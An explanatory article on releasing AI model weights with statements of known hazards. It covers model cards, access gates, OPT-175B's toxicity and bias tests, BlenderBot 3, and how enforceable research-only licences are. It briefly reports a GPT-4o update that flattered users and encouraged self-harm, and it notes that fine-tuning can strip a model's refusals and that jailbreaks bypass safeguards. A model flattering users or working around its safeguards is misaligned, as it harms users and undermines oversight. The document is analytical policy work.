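# Releasing AI model weights to researchers with a statement of their known hazards

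## Model weights, model cards and what a hazard disclosure contains

An AI developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy, or it can release the model itself. Some developers that release a model also publish a hazard disclosure, which is their own statement of a flaw, a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard in the model. Some of these developers allow the model to be used only for research. The disclosure usually appears in the model card, the document that comes with the model.

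### What the developer hands over

A model calculates an output from an input, such as a question, using numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on many examples, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. The weights therefore hold what the model has learned, and they can be stored in a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, the larger of which has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes). It runs on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, while the smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

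An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models open source, which is usually wrong. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) told a Harvard class that open source means releasing the training data and code as well as the weights. Most developers don't release the data and code.

When a company instead offers a model through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests), the weights never leave the company's computers. The company can watch for misuse, tighten its filters, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show what a developer gives up by publishing the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own computers. Outside evaluators found that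 the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

A hosting site can delete a model, which deters casual users. But anyone who kept a copy can share it, and the developer cannot see who has it. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users don't have to adopt it.

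Releasing weights also weakens a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who holds the weights can choose not to run them. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can undo. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They expect that enough fine-tuning will defeat any defence, so a developer can at most make the work onerous. Users also trick closed models with cleverly worded requests and sometimes fine-tune them through an API, but the company then has a chance to notice and respond. A model made by further training, merging or editing another model's weights also inherits the original's flaws.

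The same properties make weights valuable to researchers, who can inspect the model, alter it and repeat each other's tests without asking permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. It also says the most advanced of them are only several months behind the best closed models, so outsiders can freely study highly capable models.

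### From closed service to public download

A company can let nobody outside it use a model, let anybody copy the model, or choose one of several arrangements in between. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of releases into six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar list with newer examples. The table below combines the two and adds a row for weights that go only to approved researchers.

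| Access | What people outside the company can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Hosted service | Use the model through the developer's own application | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from their own software; with some models, fine-tune on the developer's servers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Weights for approved researchers | Run, inspect and alter the model once the developer accepts their application | OPT-175B (Meta) |
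| Weights for public download | Run, inspect and alter the model without asking | DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss |
| Weights, data and code for public download | All of that, and examine or repeat the training | BLOOM, Pythia |

The big break comes between the API and the first row with weights in it. Above that line the developer can change its mind.

An access gate is a step, such as an application form or vetting, that a person must pass before getting the weights. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studying possible harms in between. Legal terms are separate from access. A research-only licence lets the recipient study a model but not use it commercially or in a product, and an acceptable use policy lists the uses that the developer forbids. BLOOM's weights,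 data and code, for example, were released to everyone but with restrictions on use.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a group of researchers mostly at Google, introduced the idea of a model card. Organisations were choosing trained models for hiring, policing and medicine with no means of knowing where those models would go wrong. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and it took her own research with colleagues to show how much worse such systems performed on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such models, if there was any, contained very little that could have warned a buyer.

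"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one or two pages in nine parts, covering who made the model and how, what it is for, how well it performs and on what test data, what data it was trained on, and which ethical questions and caveats remain. The part on intended use also lists unsuitable uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. The card was meant for engineers choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions who might want a remedy.

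Above all, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers break test results down by group, and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a fault. Its example card covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The paper concludes that the detector might suit an app that finds fun moments in a photo album, but might not suit a diverse audience. A disclosure this specific helps readers decide whether to use a model.

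Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard could soon become strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. They assumed that a card would accompany a model whose release had already been decided, after a careful review found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. On this view, a warning supplements that review but cannot replace it.

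Cards have since grown, and the one for gpt-oss is more than thirty pages long. It has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), invented facts, bias, and biological, chemical and hacking risks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls model cards the main way developers disclose capabilities, limitations, safety tests and protective measures.

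### Four kinds of disclosure

What developers admit about their models falls into four kinds.

- Measured faults, such as bias or false statements. A card that Mitchell and colleagues drew up for a detector of toxic comments shows that its first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".
- Dangerous capabilities. The Chinese company Z.ai writes in the model card for *GLM-5.3*, its model of August 2026, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".
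- Weak safeguards. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models past their refusals, and that it could then neither revoke access nor add protections.
- Problems in the training data. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, suspected that unmoderated social media text had made their model, OPT-175B, readier to produce toxic language.

A reader has to treat these hazards differently. Bias and invented facts mostly affect people who use the model in good faith, and a warning gives them a reason to check the output or choose another model. A dangerous capability is something the model does well, and the worry is who will use it. How much a weak safeguard matters depends on the capability it restricts, so a reader who learns that refusals are easy to remove also needs to know what the model can do without them. Problems in the data can explain a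 fault and suggest a repair, but developers often give little detail about them. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered.

Developers also report dangers that they looked for and did not find. To simulate what an attacker might do with the weights, OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and chemistry and another for hacking. Its safety advisory group concluded that neither version reached the level the company classes as High. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model already came close to the scores of the version trained for biology and chemistry.

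This second test concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. The test is sensible because banning one model achieves little if an equally capable one is easily available. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a long series of releases can add a great deal of risk even if each adds an acceptable amount. NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach but cautioned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

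All of these are statements by the developer. Outsiders also find flaws, through a separate process. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, ran their own tests and found it on a par with leading American models at security investigation and at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai itself issued a warning with the next version, in August.

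An outsider who finds a flaw in a closed model can report it to the one company able to fix it. A report about an open-weight model also has to reach the people who run copies or have built on them, and nobody has a list of those people. Flaws can also carry over from one company's model to another's. This is one reason *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues) calls for a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A companion piece, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), asks developers to protect the independent researchers who look for flaws.

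### The reasoning behind a release with a warning

Developers who publish a model together with its known faults usually reason that they should admit the faults, let researchers study them, limit use in the meantime, and fix them before wide deployment. Zhang, Roller and colleagues set out most of this reasoning for OPT-175B. They called the technology premature for commercial deployment and chose a non-commercial licence so that people would first work on measuring its limitations.

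A developer can disclose only the hazards it knows about, and its knowledge comes from tests. Zhang quotes February 2026 testimony to the Canadian House of Commons by David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who said that existing tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". If a model card doesn't mention a hazard, the developer may have looked for it and found nothing, or may never have looked.

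Researchers can study released weights only if they can afford to run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, cost at least $200,000 for a compressed version and $300,000 at its original precision, excluding servers. The figure for DeepSeek v3 is $256,000. Researchers can instead rent computers or use a smaller model trained to imitate the large one, which may run on a single chip, but a fault in the large model may not appear in the smaller one. Sparse documentation also limits research, even when researchers can afford the hardware.

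The limits on use may not hold. Solaiman considers gates on downloadable models technically unreliable because researchers share things with colleagues without the developer seeing it, though she still thinks a gate is worth having as a barrier. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days in. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. NTIA notes that licence restrictions on use can be hard to enforce, and Lambert says courts have yet to test many of the licence terms now in use.

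A repair can come too late or reach too few people. Solaiman estimated that substantial research between the stages of a release takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3 publicly two weeks after its warning about the model. If the weights are already out, the faulty version stays in circulation alongside the repaired one.

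People disagree about whether a hazard warning moves responsibility from the developer to the user. A developer can argue that users who ignored a plain warning chose the risk themselves, while a critic can answer that the warning proves the developer knew about the hazard. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of language-technology researchers said professionals should bear ethical responsibility for later misuse of a system they had made public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm.

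A warning may also tell attackers where to look. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, acknowledges that findings meant for defenders can also point adversaries to vulnerable systems and effective attacks, especially for open-weight models, which no one can patch centrally. It distinguishes information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker would need. People who accept this distinction can still disagree about which kind of information a given model card contains.

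## OPT-175B, a release built around its own faults

On 3 May 2022 Meta released OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers), a family of language models. The largest, OPT-175B, has 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, the OpenAI model it imitates. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a paid API, so outsiders could see what the model wrote but had little chance of finding out why. Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to have a model of that size whose workings they could examine. They published it with a long account of its bias, toxicity and other faults, and asked others to study them.

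### Who could get what

Meta trained OPT in nine sizes. Anyone could download the eight smaller models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Meta AI's launch announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), offered sizes up to 30 billion immediately and promised the 66-billion model soon. When that model was released, Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* reported that it needed no access request either.

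Access to OPT-175B was by application, open to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. By late July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model and Meta had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, about 300 of them universities, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). Meta checked each form by hand before sending a download link, and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or laboratory email address, and described their planned research in detail. These criteria favoured established researchers. Someone with no publications and no institution would have struggled to get access, however good their ideas for studying the model's faults.

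The same licence covers all nine sizes. Its text, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022*, lets people copy and alter the models only for "non-commercial research purposes". It rules out commercial and production use, military and nuclear work, biometric processing, and surveillance, including research on surveillance. Meta supplies the models "with all faults". Anyone who uses them where a failure could cause serious injury, which under the licence includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, does so at their own risk. Users must also cover Meta's losses from any claim that arises from their use.

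Nobody vetted the people who downloaded the smaller models, so the licence was the only limit on how they used them, and licence terms are hard to enforce. Some users may not have seen the correct terms, because Hugging Face at first labelled the 30-billion-parameter model with the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. It corrected the label after a user questioned it in a forum thread, *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

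Meta also published its code and a logbook of the training, which ran on 992 data-centre chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers changed several settings midway when training became unstable. Developers usually leave out such details, but Zhang and colleagues included them because they wanted to be accountable for how they had built the model. They also shared the weights for an environmental reason, since a group that reuses a model does not have to train its own. They estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about twice that with trial runs and downtime, compared with an estimated 500 tonnes for GPT-3.

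### The hazard tests

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B mainly with Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API.

The OPT-175B team measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of opening phrases for a model to continue. They sampled 10,000 prompts and had OPT-175B continue each one 25 times, generating 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. They then averaged the estimated probability that a continuation was toxic, grouping the results by how toxic the prompt was. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than either Davinci or Google's PaLM, and all three models produced more of it as the prompts became more toxic.

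Two more tests measured stereotyping. The first, CrowS-Pairs, pairs a sentence expressing a stereotype about a group with one expressing the opposite. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotype as more likely, so a model with no preference would score 50. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 67.2. OPT-175B did worse in seven of the nine categories, with the widest gap on race (68.6 against 64.7). The two tied on disability, and OPT-175B did better on religion.

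StereoSet also checks whether a model understands language at all, since a model that chose sentences at random would look unbiased. It combines two percentages. The language modelling score (LMS) records how often the model prefers a sensible sentence to a meaningless one, and the stereotype score (SS) records how often it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. The combined score is

LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

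so a perfect model, with an LMS of 100 and an SS of 50, gets 100. OPT-175B had an LMS of 74.8 and an SS of 59.9, which gives 60.0. Davinci had 77.6 and 60.8, which gives 60.8. OPT-175B therefore chose stereotypes slightly less often than Davinci here, having chosen them slightly more often in CrowS-Pairs. The margins are small in both tests, and together they suggest a model about as biased as GPT-3.

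The last two tests concerned conversation. SaferDialogues measures how well a model recovers, usually by apologising, after it has said something unsafe. OPT-175B did about as well on it as Reddit 2.7B, a much smaller model trained on Reddit discussions. The other test, a set of "unit tests", scores how unsafe a model's replies are at four levels of sensitivity, with lower scores meaning safer replies.

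| Model | Safe | Realistic | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit 2.7B | .300 | .261 | .450 | .439 |
| BlenderBot 1 | .028 | .150 | .250 | .194 |
| R2C2 BlenderBot | .022 | .133 | .289 | .222 |
| OPT-175B | .033 | .261 | .567 | .283 |

On safe topics, OPT-175B nearly matched Meta's two BlenderBot chatbots. At the "Unsafe" level, its score was the worst of the four and more than twice that of BlenderBot 1. The BlenderBots had an advantage because Meta had fine-tuned them on selected conversations but had not done so for OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues advised doing the same kind of fine-tuning before using OPT-175B for dialogue.

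"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" also describes faults without giving scores for them. When given a direct instruction or question, OPT-175B tended to write a dialogue beginning with those words instead of following the instruction or answering the question. It also repeated itself, got stuck in loops and stated falsehoods. It could produce toxic text even after a fairly harmless prompt, and prompts designed to elicit such text were "trivial to find".

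### The Reddit text

The training data included a large collection of Reddit comments. Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which removed about two-thirds of the collection. They did this to turn branching discussions into readable documents, not to remove abuse. They suspected that this unmoderated text explained the toxic output. They thought it was also the likely reason for the CrowS-Pairs result, since earlier research had found more stereotypes in the Reddit collection than in sources such as Wikipedia.

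The same text may have made OPT-175B better at recognising abuse. Its developers asked it and Davinci whether English statements from the ETHOS dataset were racist or sexist. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model catches most of the hateful statements and raises few false alarms. When the prompt included several worked examples and asked for a yes or no, OPT-175B scored .759 and Davinci .354.

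That gap probably overstates the difference. Davinci had scored .628 with no examples and .616 with one, so its fall to .354 with several looks more like a problem with the setup than a lack of ability. Zhang and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's API might apply safety controls that interfered with the answers. With "neither" added as a third option, OPT-175B scored .812 and Davinci .672. OPT-175B was ahead in all four versions of the test, though, so some advantage seems real.

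If the explanation is right, a developer who removed the Reddit text would get a politer model that might be worse at spotting hate speech. Someone building a moderation tool and someone building a chatbot could reasonably want different training data. Zhang and colleagues left that decision to the model's users, and advised them to add protections or, where appropriate, not to use the model.

### Why Meta left the faults in

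Zhang and colleagues cite thirteen papers on methods for reducing toxicity and bias, but they applied none of the methods because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. That choice is useful for research, since anyone studying where toxic output comes from, or whether a fix works, needs a model that hasn't already been fixed. It also meant that everyone who built on OPT had to make the fixes themselves.

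They still called the technology "premature for commercial deployment", and the model card says Meta did not release OPT-175B for production or real-world use. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, said much more testing was needed and should be done "by community researchers, not inside closed research labs". She also acknowledged a lot of interest within Meta in using OPT-175B commercially, according to BINUS University's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022).

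### What the tests could not show

Zhang and colleagues warned that their benchmarks had shortcomings and might not capture all of the model's limitations. Their explanation for the toxicity is also untested, since they report no comparison with a version trained without the Reddit text.

None of the tests measured how much OPT-175B would help someone produce spam, propaganda or harassment in bulk. No one fine-tuned it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, which OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. The comparison with GPT-3 doesn't measure marginal risk either, because OpenAI kept control of GPT-3, whereas Meta gave up control of OPT-175B.

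A bigger gap is that the bias and toxicity results and the model card cover only OPT-175B, the one model behind an access gate. People who downloaded one of the other eight had to guess how far the results applied to it. A smaller model might be less fluent and so less persuasive when it is offensive, or it might simply be worse. Reddit 2.7B, also a small model, did much worse than OPT-175B even on safe topics, though it was trained on different data.

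The data sheet, a standard form describing the training data, is less candid than the rest of the paper. Asked whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment of particular groups, Zhang and colleagues write about building infrastructure for collecting data and leave out the Reddit text they blame for stereotypes a few pages earlier. They are also asked twice whether the data relates to people. They first answer that some documents do, but later answer "No", and then put "N/A" for the questions about notifying those people and getting their consent.

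### What researchers did with it

In July 2022 Meta AI listed eleven kinds of work that applicants had proposed, including protein design, quantum physics, mathematical proofs, data compression, clinical records and translation for languages with little training text. At most two relate to the disclosed hazards. One is the moderation of online platforms, which might use the model's ability to recognise abuse. The other is "bias analysis in survey interview research", which sounds like a study of bias in surveys rather than in OPT. None is clearly a study of why OPT-175B is toxic or how to fix it.

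The list is weak evidence about what came later, since Meta chose the examples and they describe plans made within three months of the release. Two later surveys of the literature don't settle the question either, because they count which models researchers used, not whether the researchers were investigating a model's faults. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found 15,126 that used an open-weight model from Meta, but they attribute Meta's lead mainly to Llama, its later family of models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, covered 157,446 papers across the sciences. In the figures for 2026, OPT is not listed separately and would fall under "other open-weight", a group that appears in 7 per cent of papers using a single family of models.

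*OPT-IML* (2022), the clearest follow-up on a disclosed fault, addresses the original model's difficulty with instructions. It describes versions of OPT that Meta fine-tuned on a large set of tasks written as instructions. Across 14 standard language tests, the 175-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 61.4 to 68.2 per cent when the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples, it barely changed, from 69.9 to 70.3 per cent. This pattern is consistent with that fault, because examples could already show the original model what to do without instructions.

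### Meta's own chatbot

The best-documented work on toxicity also came from Meta. In August 2022, three months after calling the technology premature for commercial use, the company put a chatbot built on OPT-175B on a public website for adults in the United States. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) presented the chatbot as a research demonstration. Users had to confirm that they understood it was for research and entertainment and could say untrue or offensive things, and agree not to deliberately provoke it.

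BlenderBot 3 had the protections that OPT-175B lacked. Meta fine-tuned it for conversation and added a separate program to check both the user's message and the bot's reply, according to the technical report *BlenderBot 3* (2022). A keyword list provided a second check, and the bot had prepared answers for topics such as self-harm. If either check flagged a problem, the bot changed the subject. Meta AI reported that even without these added safeguards, the fine-tuned model did better than OPT-175B on safety and bias tests. This supports the OPT paper's advice that fine-tuning on selected conversations would help.

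Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that within days of its release, Meta's chatbot was repeating Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms and failures, includes a report on the episode. Fortune (2022) noted that Meta had said from the start that the bot could be wrong and inconsistent. Pineau called the replies painful to see but defended public demonstrations as the way to build sturdier systems.

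According to Pineau, a quarter of participants gave feedback, and users flagged 0.11 per cent of 260,000 messages from the bot as inappropriate, which would be a little under 300. The true number could well be higher, because this count includes only the bad replies that users noticed and reported. A low rate can also hide a serious fault, since a handful of antisemitic replies was enough to make the news.

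The demonstration did produce research on the hazards. Because Meta planned to train later versions on users' feedback, people who sent the bot abuse could make it worse. *BlenderBot 3* reports an experiment in which half of the simulated users were "trolls". Ordinary training left the model with an error rate of 31 per cent, and methods that evaluated each user's whole record as well as each message cut this to 12 per cent. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes Meta's later release of more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from users who had agreed to share them. Researchers who had never been approved for access to the model could study this data.

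### Leaks, misuse and later use

There seems to be no public report that the weights of OPT-175B leaked. By contrast, *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a user of the forum 4chan posted Meta's LLaMA soon after applications opened in 2023. There also seems to be no documented case of someone outside Meta using OPT to cause harm. The lack of such reports is only mildly reassuring, because Meta could not see what people did with their copies, and text from OPT carries no label, so a spammer who used it might never have been detected.

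The access gate controlled who received the weights of OPT-175B, but people could use the model without them. Alpa's *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation* was a public website run by the developers of a system for serving large models. It warned visitors that the output might be offensive and that "no safety measures are in place". In September 2022, Synced's promotional article *Using State-Of-The-Art AI Models for Free* invited readers to try OPT-175B through another service, Colossal-AI, "without any registration whatsoever". So within five months of the release, anyone with a web browser could get text from the unrepaired model. These services were still safer than a leak in one respect, because their operators kept the weights and could shut the sites down. The gate therefore mainly restricted research that needed the weights, such as inspecting the model's internals or fine-tuning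 it. Hardware was a second barrier to that work, since Alpa put the memory needed just to run the model at 350 gigabytes, or 22 of the cheaper data-centre chips of the time.

The smaller models are still in wide use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model cards, lists OPT models among the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. A list of OPT-type models on Hugging Face shows one with 9.21 million downloads and the next with 388,000, though these counts don't measure the number of users, since automated software can fetch the same model many times. The list also includes derivative models for tasks such as writing emails, many of them made from the versions with 125 million and 350 million parameters, for which Meta published no hazard scores. Even the page for the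 66-billion-parameter model has a card written by Hugging Face staff. Meta's own card, which is for OPT-175B, is in an appendix to the paper by Zhang and colleagues.

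## How research-only licences and access gates work

Meta required an application for OPT-175B, so it could refuse applicants before they downloaded the weights. After the download, the licence restricted how they could use the weights, but Meta could not see what they did on their own computers.

### From application to redistribution

Reviewers can check what applicants write about themselves by looking up a publication or comparing an email address with the university on the form, and they can judge whether the project makes sense. They can't tell from this what the applicant will do with the weights, and they learn little about the people around the applicant. Meta AI counted its approvals by "entities", about 80 of them industry research laboratories, so one approval could let many unvetted people get the weights.

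The recipient then has to accept the terms. Under Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), clicking "I Accept" or using the software counts as agreement. Someone who accepts for an employer promises that they have the authority to do so. Meta can record a click, but it can't tell whether the person read the terms or whether a laboratory told its staff about them.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer refuse them access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can't trace misuse to its source after the weights are public. An access gate helps slightly, because the developer has a list of everyone it gave a copy to. If the weights leak, the list narrows down who could have leaked them, but it doesn't show who has them now.

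Once users have the weights, the developer relies on their promise to follow the licence. The OPT licence ends automatically if the user breaks any of its terms, and Meta can also end it at any time by giving notice. However, the former licensee still has a working model, and Meta would have to learn about the breach from a publication, a product or an informant.

One of these promises, not to remove "any usage restrictions" or "enable functionality disabled by Meta", could hinder safety research. Testing how easily fine-tuning removes a safeguard, for example, would break it. This mattered little for OPT-175B, which had no trained refusals to remove. But Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found a similar clause in the terms for Meta's later Llama 3.2, with no exception for good-faith research. They report that researchers say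 such clauses deter them from studying the safety of released models.

The OPT licence lets the recipient distribute copies and derivative models for non-commercial research, provided that each comes with the licence and a one-line attribution notice, but it does not mention the application form. An approved researcher could therefore argue that the licence allowed them to give OPT-175B to a colleague who had never applied. This is unclear, because the licence is also personal to the recipient, who can't sublicense it. Presumably the colleague would have to accept the same terms from Meta.

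The sender doesn't have to include the model card or the results of the hazard tests. The licence does make permission depend on "compliance with the Documentation", meaning any written information that Meta supplies about the software, which probably includes a model card. But most of a model card's warnings describe the model without telling the user to do anything, so it is unclear what complying with them would involve.

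### Four families of licence

Developers who release weights mostly choose from four types of licence, which differ in what they restrict and what must accompany a copy.

| Family | Examples | Permitted use | Forbidden use | What must accompany a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom research licence | OPT, the first LLaMA | Non-commercial research | Commercial and production use, and listed uses such as surveillance | The licence and an attribution notice |
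| Creative Commons non-commercial | CC BY-NC, CC BY-NC-SA | Any non-commercial use | Commercial use | Attribution; some versions also require the same terms on derivatives |
| Responsible AI licence (RAIL) | BLOOM's RAIL, OpenRAIL-M | Commercial or non-commercial use | Listed harmful uses, such as disinformation | The restrictions on use |
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Any use | None | The licence text and copyright notices |

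Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* repeats the OPT licence almost word for word. Its main addition is a set of export-control terms, which forbid users from being in a comprehensively sanctioned country, passing the software to anyone on a government's restricted list, or disguising their location. Both licences also cover "any data produced by the Software", so a company that used OPT to write training text for a commercial product would break the licence even if the product didn't contain OPT.

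Creative Commons licences are more common for datasets and written or visual content. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines their non-commercial versions as licences that restrict commercial use and differ on whether people may share modified versions. These licences contain no list of harmful uses, so someone who generates racist abuse as a hobby may comply with the non-commercial term, while a company would breach it by using the model in a harmless product. According to Chae and colleagues, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, deals with this by attaching an acceptable use policy to its non-commercial licence.

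Unlike a research-only licence, a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) allows business use but forbids particular conduct. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorted the restrictions in such licences into 22 clauses and found that almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly every clause prohibits a use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAILs on 12.1 per cent of models and open-source licences on 61.5 per cent.

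Permissive licences require only that people keep the licence text and notices. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for restrictions on use, because it deliberately grants broad rights without conditions and sets out in full what redistributors must do. Some developers publish restrictions anyway. The Chinese company Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a separate usage policy, which the models' cards and licences don't mention. If the policy forbids something the licence allows, a user can cite the licence.

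### The open-source objection

The Open Source Definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, prohibits a licence from discriminating against fields of endeavour. A licence that forbids either military or business use therefore doesn't meet the definition. The Initiative has objected on these grounds to calling Meta's Llama models open source.

This is partly an argument about a name, and a developer can avoid it by calling the model open-weight. But licence restrictions also cause a practical problem when programmers combine components from many sources, because restrictions on one can conflict with the terms of another. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require derivatives to keep the same terms and forbid adding further restrictions. A programmer who merges GPL material with a RAIL model may therefore be unable to satisfy both licences.

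A deeper objection is that a company alone decides what everyone else may do. Henderson and Lemley think legislatures should ban harmful uses, since legislation is open to public oversight and company terms are not. They suggest that a blanket ban on medical diagnosis, which a cautious company might well write, could do more harm than good if it became widespread. But private terms can forbid conduct that a government can't. In the United States, the First Amendment protects some hate speech and disinformation that a developer may still not want its model used for.

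*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the use of open-source licences for weights is actively debated, and that leading releases still rely on licences written by their developers.

### Why the terms may not bind

Ordinary open-source licences rely on copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who copies without meeting them infringes, even if they never agreed to the licence. But a contract binds only the people who made it. So whether a developer can take legal action against people who never agreed to its licence depends largely on whether it owns a copyright in the weights.

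Henderson and Lemley think that US copyright law usually doesn't protect model weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have exercised creative control over a work and formed its expressive elements. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

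One reply is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no person wrote directly. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer did write, whereas weights have no such original. A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. But the United States has no separate database right, and gathering whatever is available on the internet involves little creative selection. Even if the dataset were protected, the model would rarely resemble it closely enough to count as a copy. Copyright probably does cover the software that runs the weights, but users can run them with other software.

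No court has settled whether copyright covers model weights. This matters for the OPT licence, which grants permission "under Meta's copyright interests" and doesn't mention weights in its definition of the software. If there is no copyright in the weights, nobody needed the permission Meta granted.

That leaves contract, which requires assent. US courts generally enforce terms that a person has to click to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. An access gate helps because the developer deals directly with everyone it approves and can require them to click. Someone who downloaded one of the smaller OPT models without applying may not have clicked to accept anything, in which case Meta would have to rely on the clause that treats use as acceptance.

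Federal copyright law can override an otherwise valid contract that recreates copyright by other means. Courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on commercial use of a database, a ruling that favours research-only terms. Henderson and Lemley expect the appeals court that covers New York to be less receptive if the forbidden use amounts to copying uncopyrighted material. They think bans on specific misuses are more likely to be upheld. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy and has little to do with copying.

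Other laws offer little help. The main US computer-crime statute punishes people for breaking into systems, and Henderson and Lemley consider it a stretch to apply that statute to someone who removes safeguards from a model they lawfully hold. The Copyright Office has said that fine-tuning a model past its guardrails doesn't violate the ban on circumventing copy protection.

Research-only licences are weakest after a leak. Someone who downloads the weights from a file-sharing network has not agreed to the licence, so the developer has no contract to enforce against them, and if copyright doesn't cover the weights, it may have no other claim. The developer could sue the person who leaked the weights if it can identify them, but an individual researcher is unlikely to be able to pay for the damage, and winning the case would not remove the copies from circulation.

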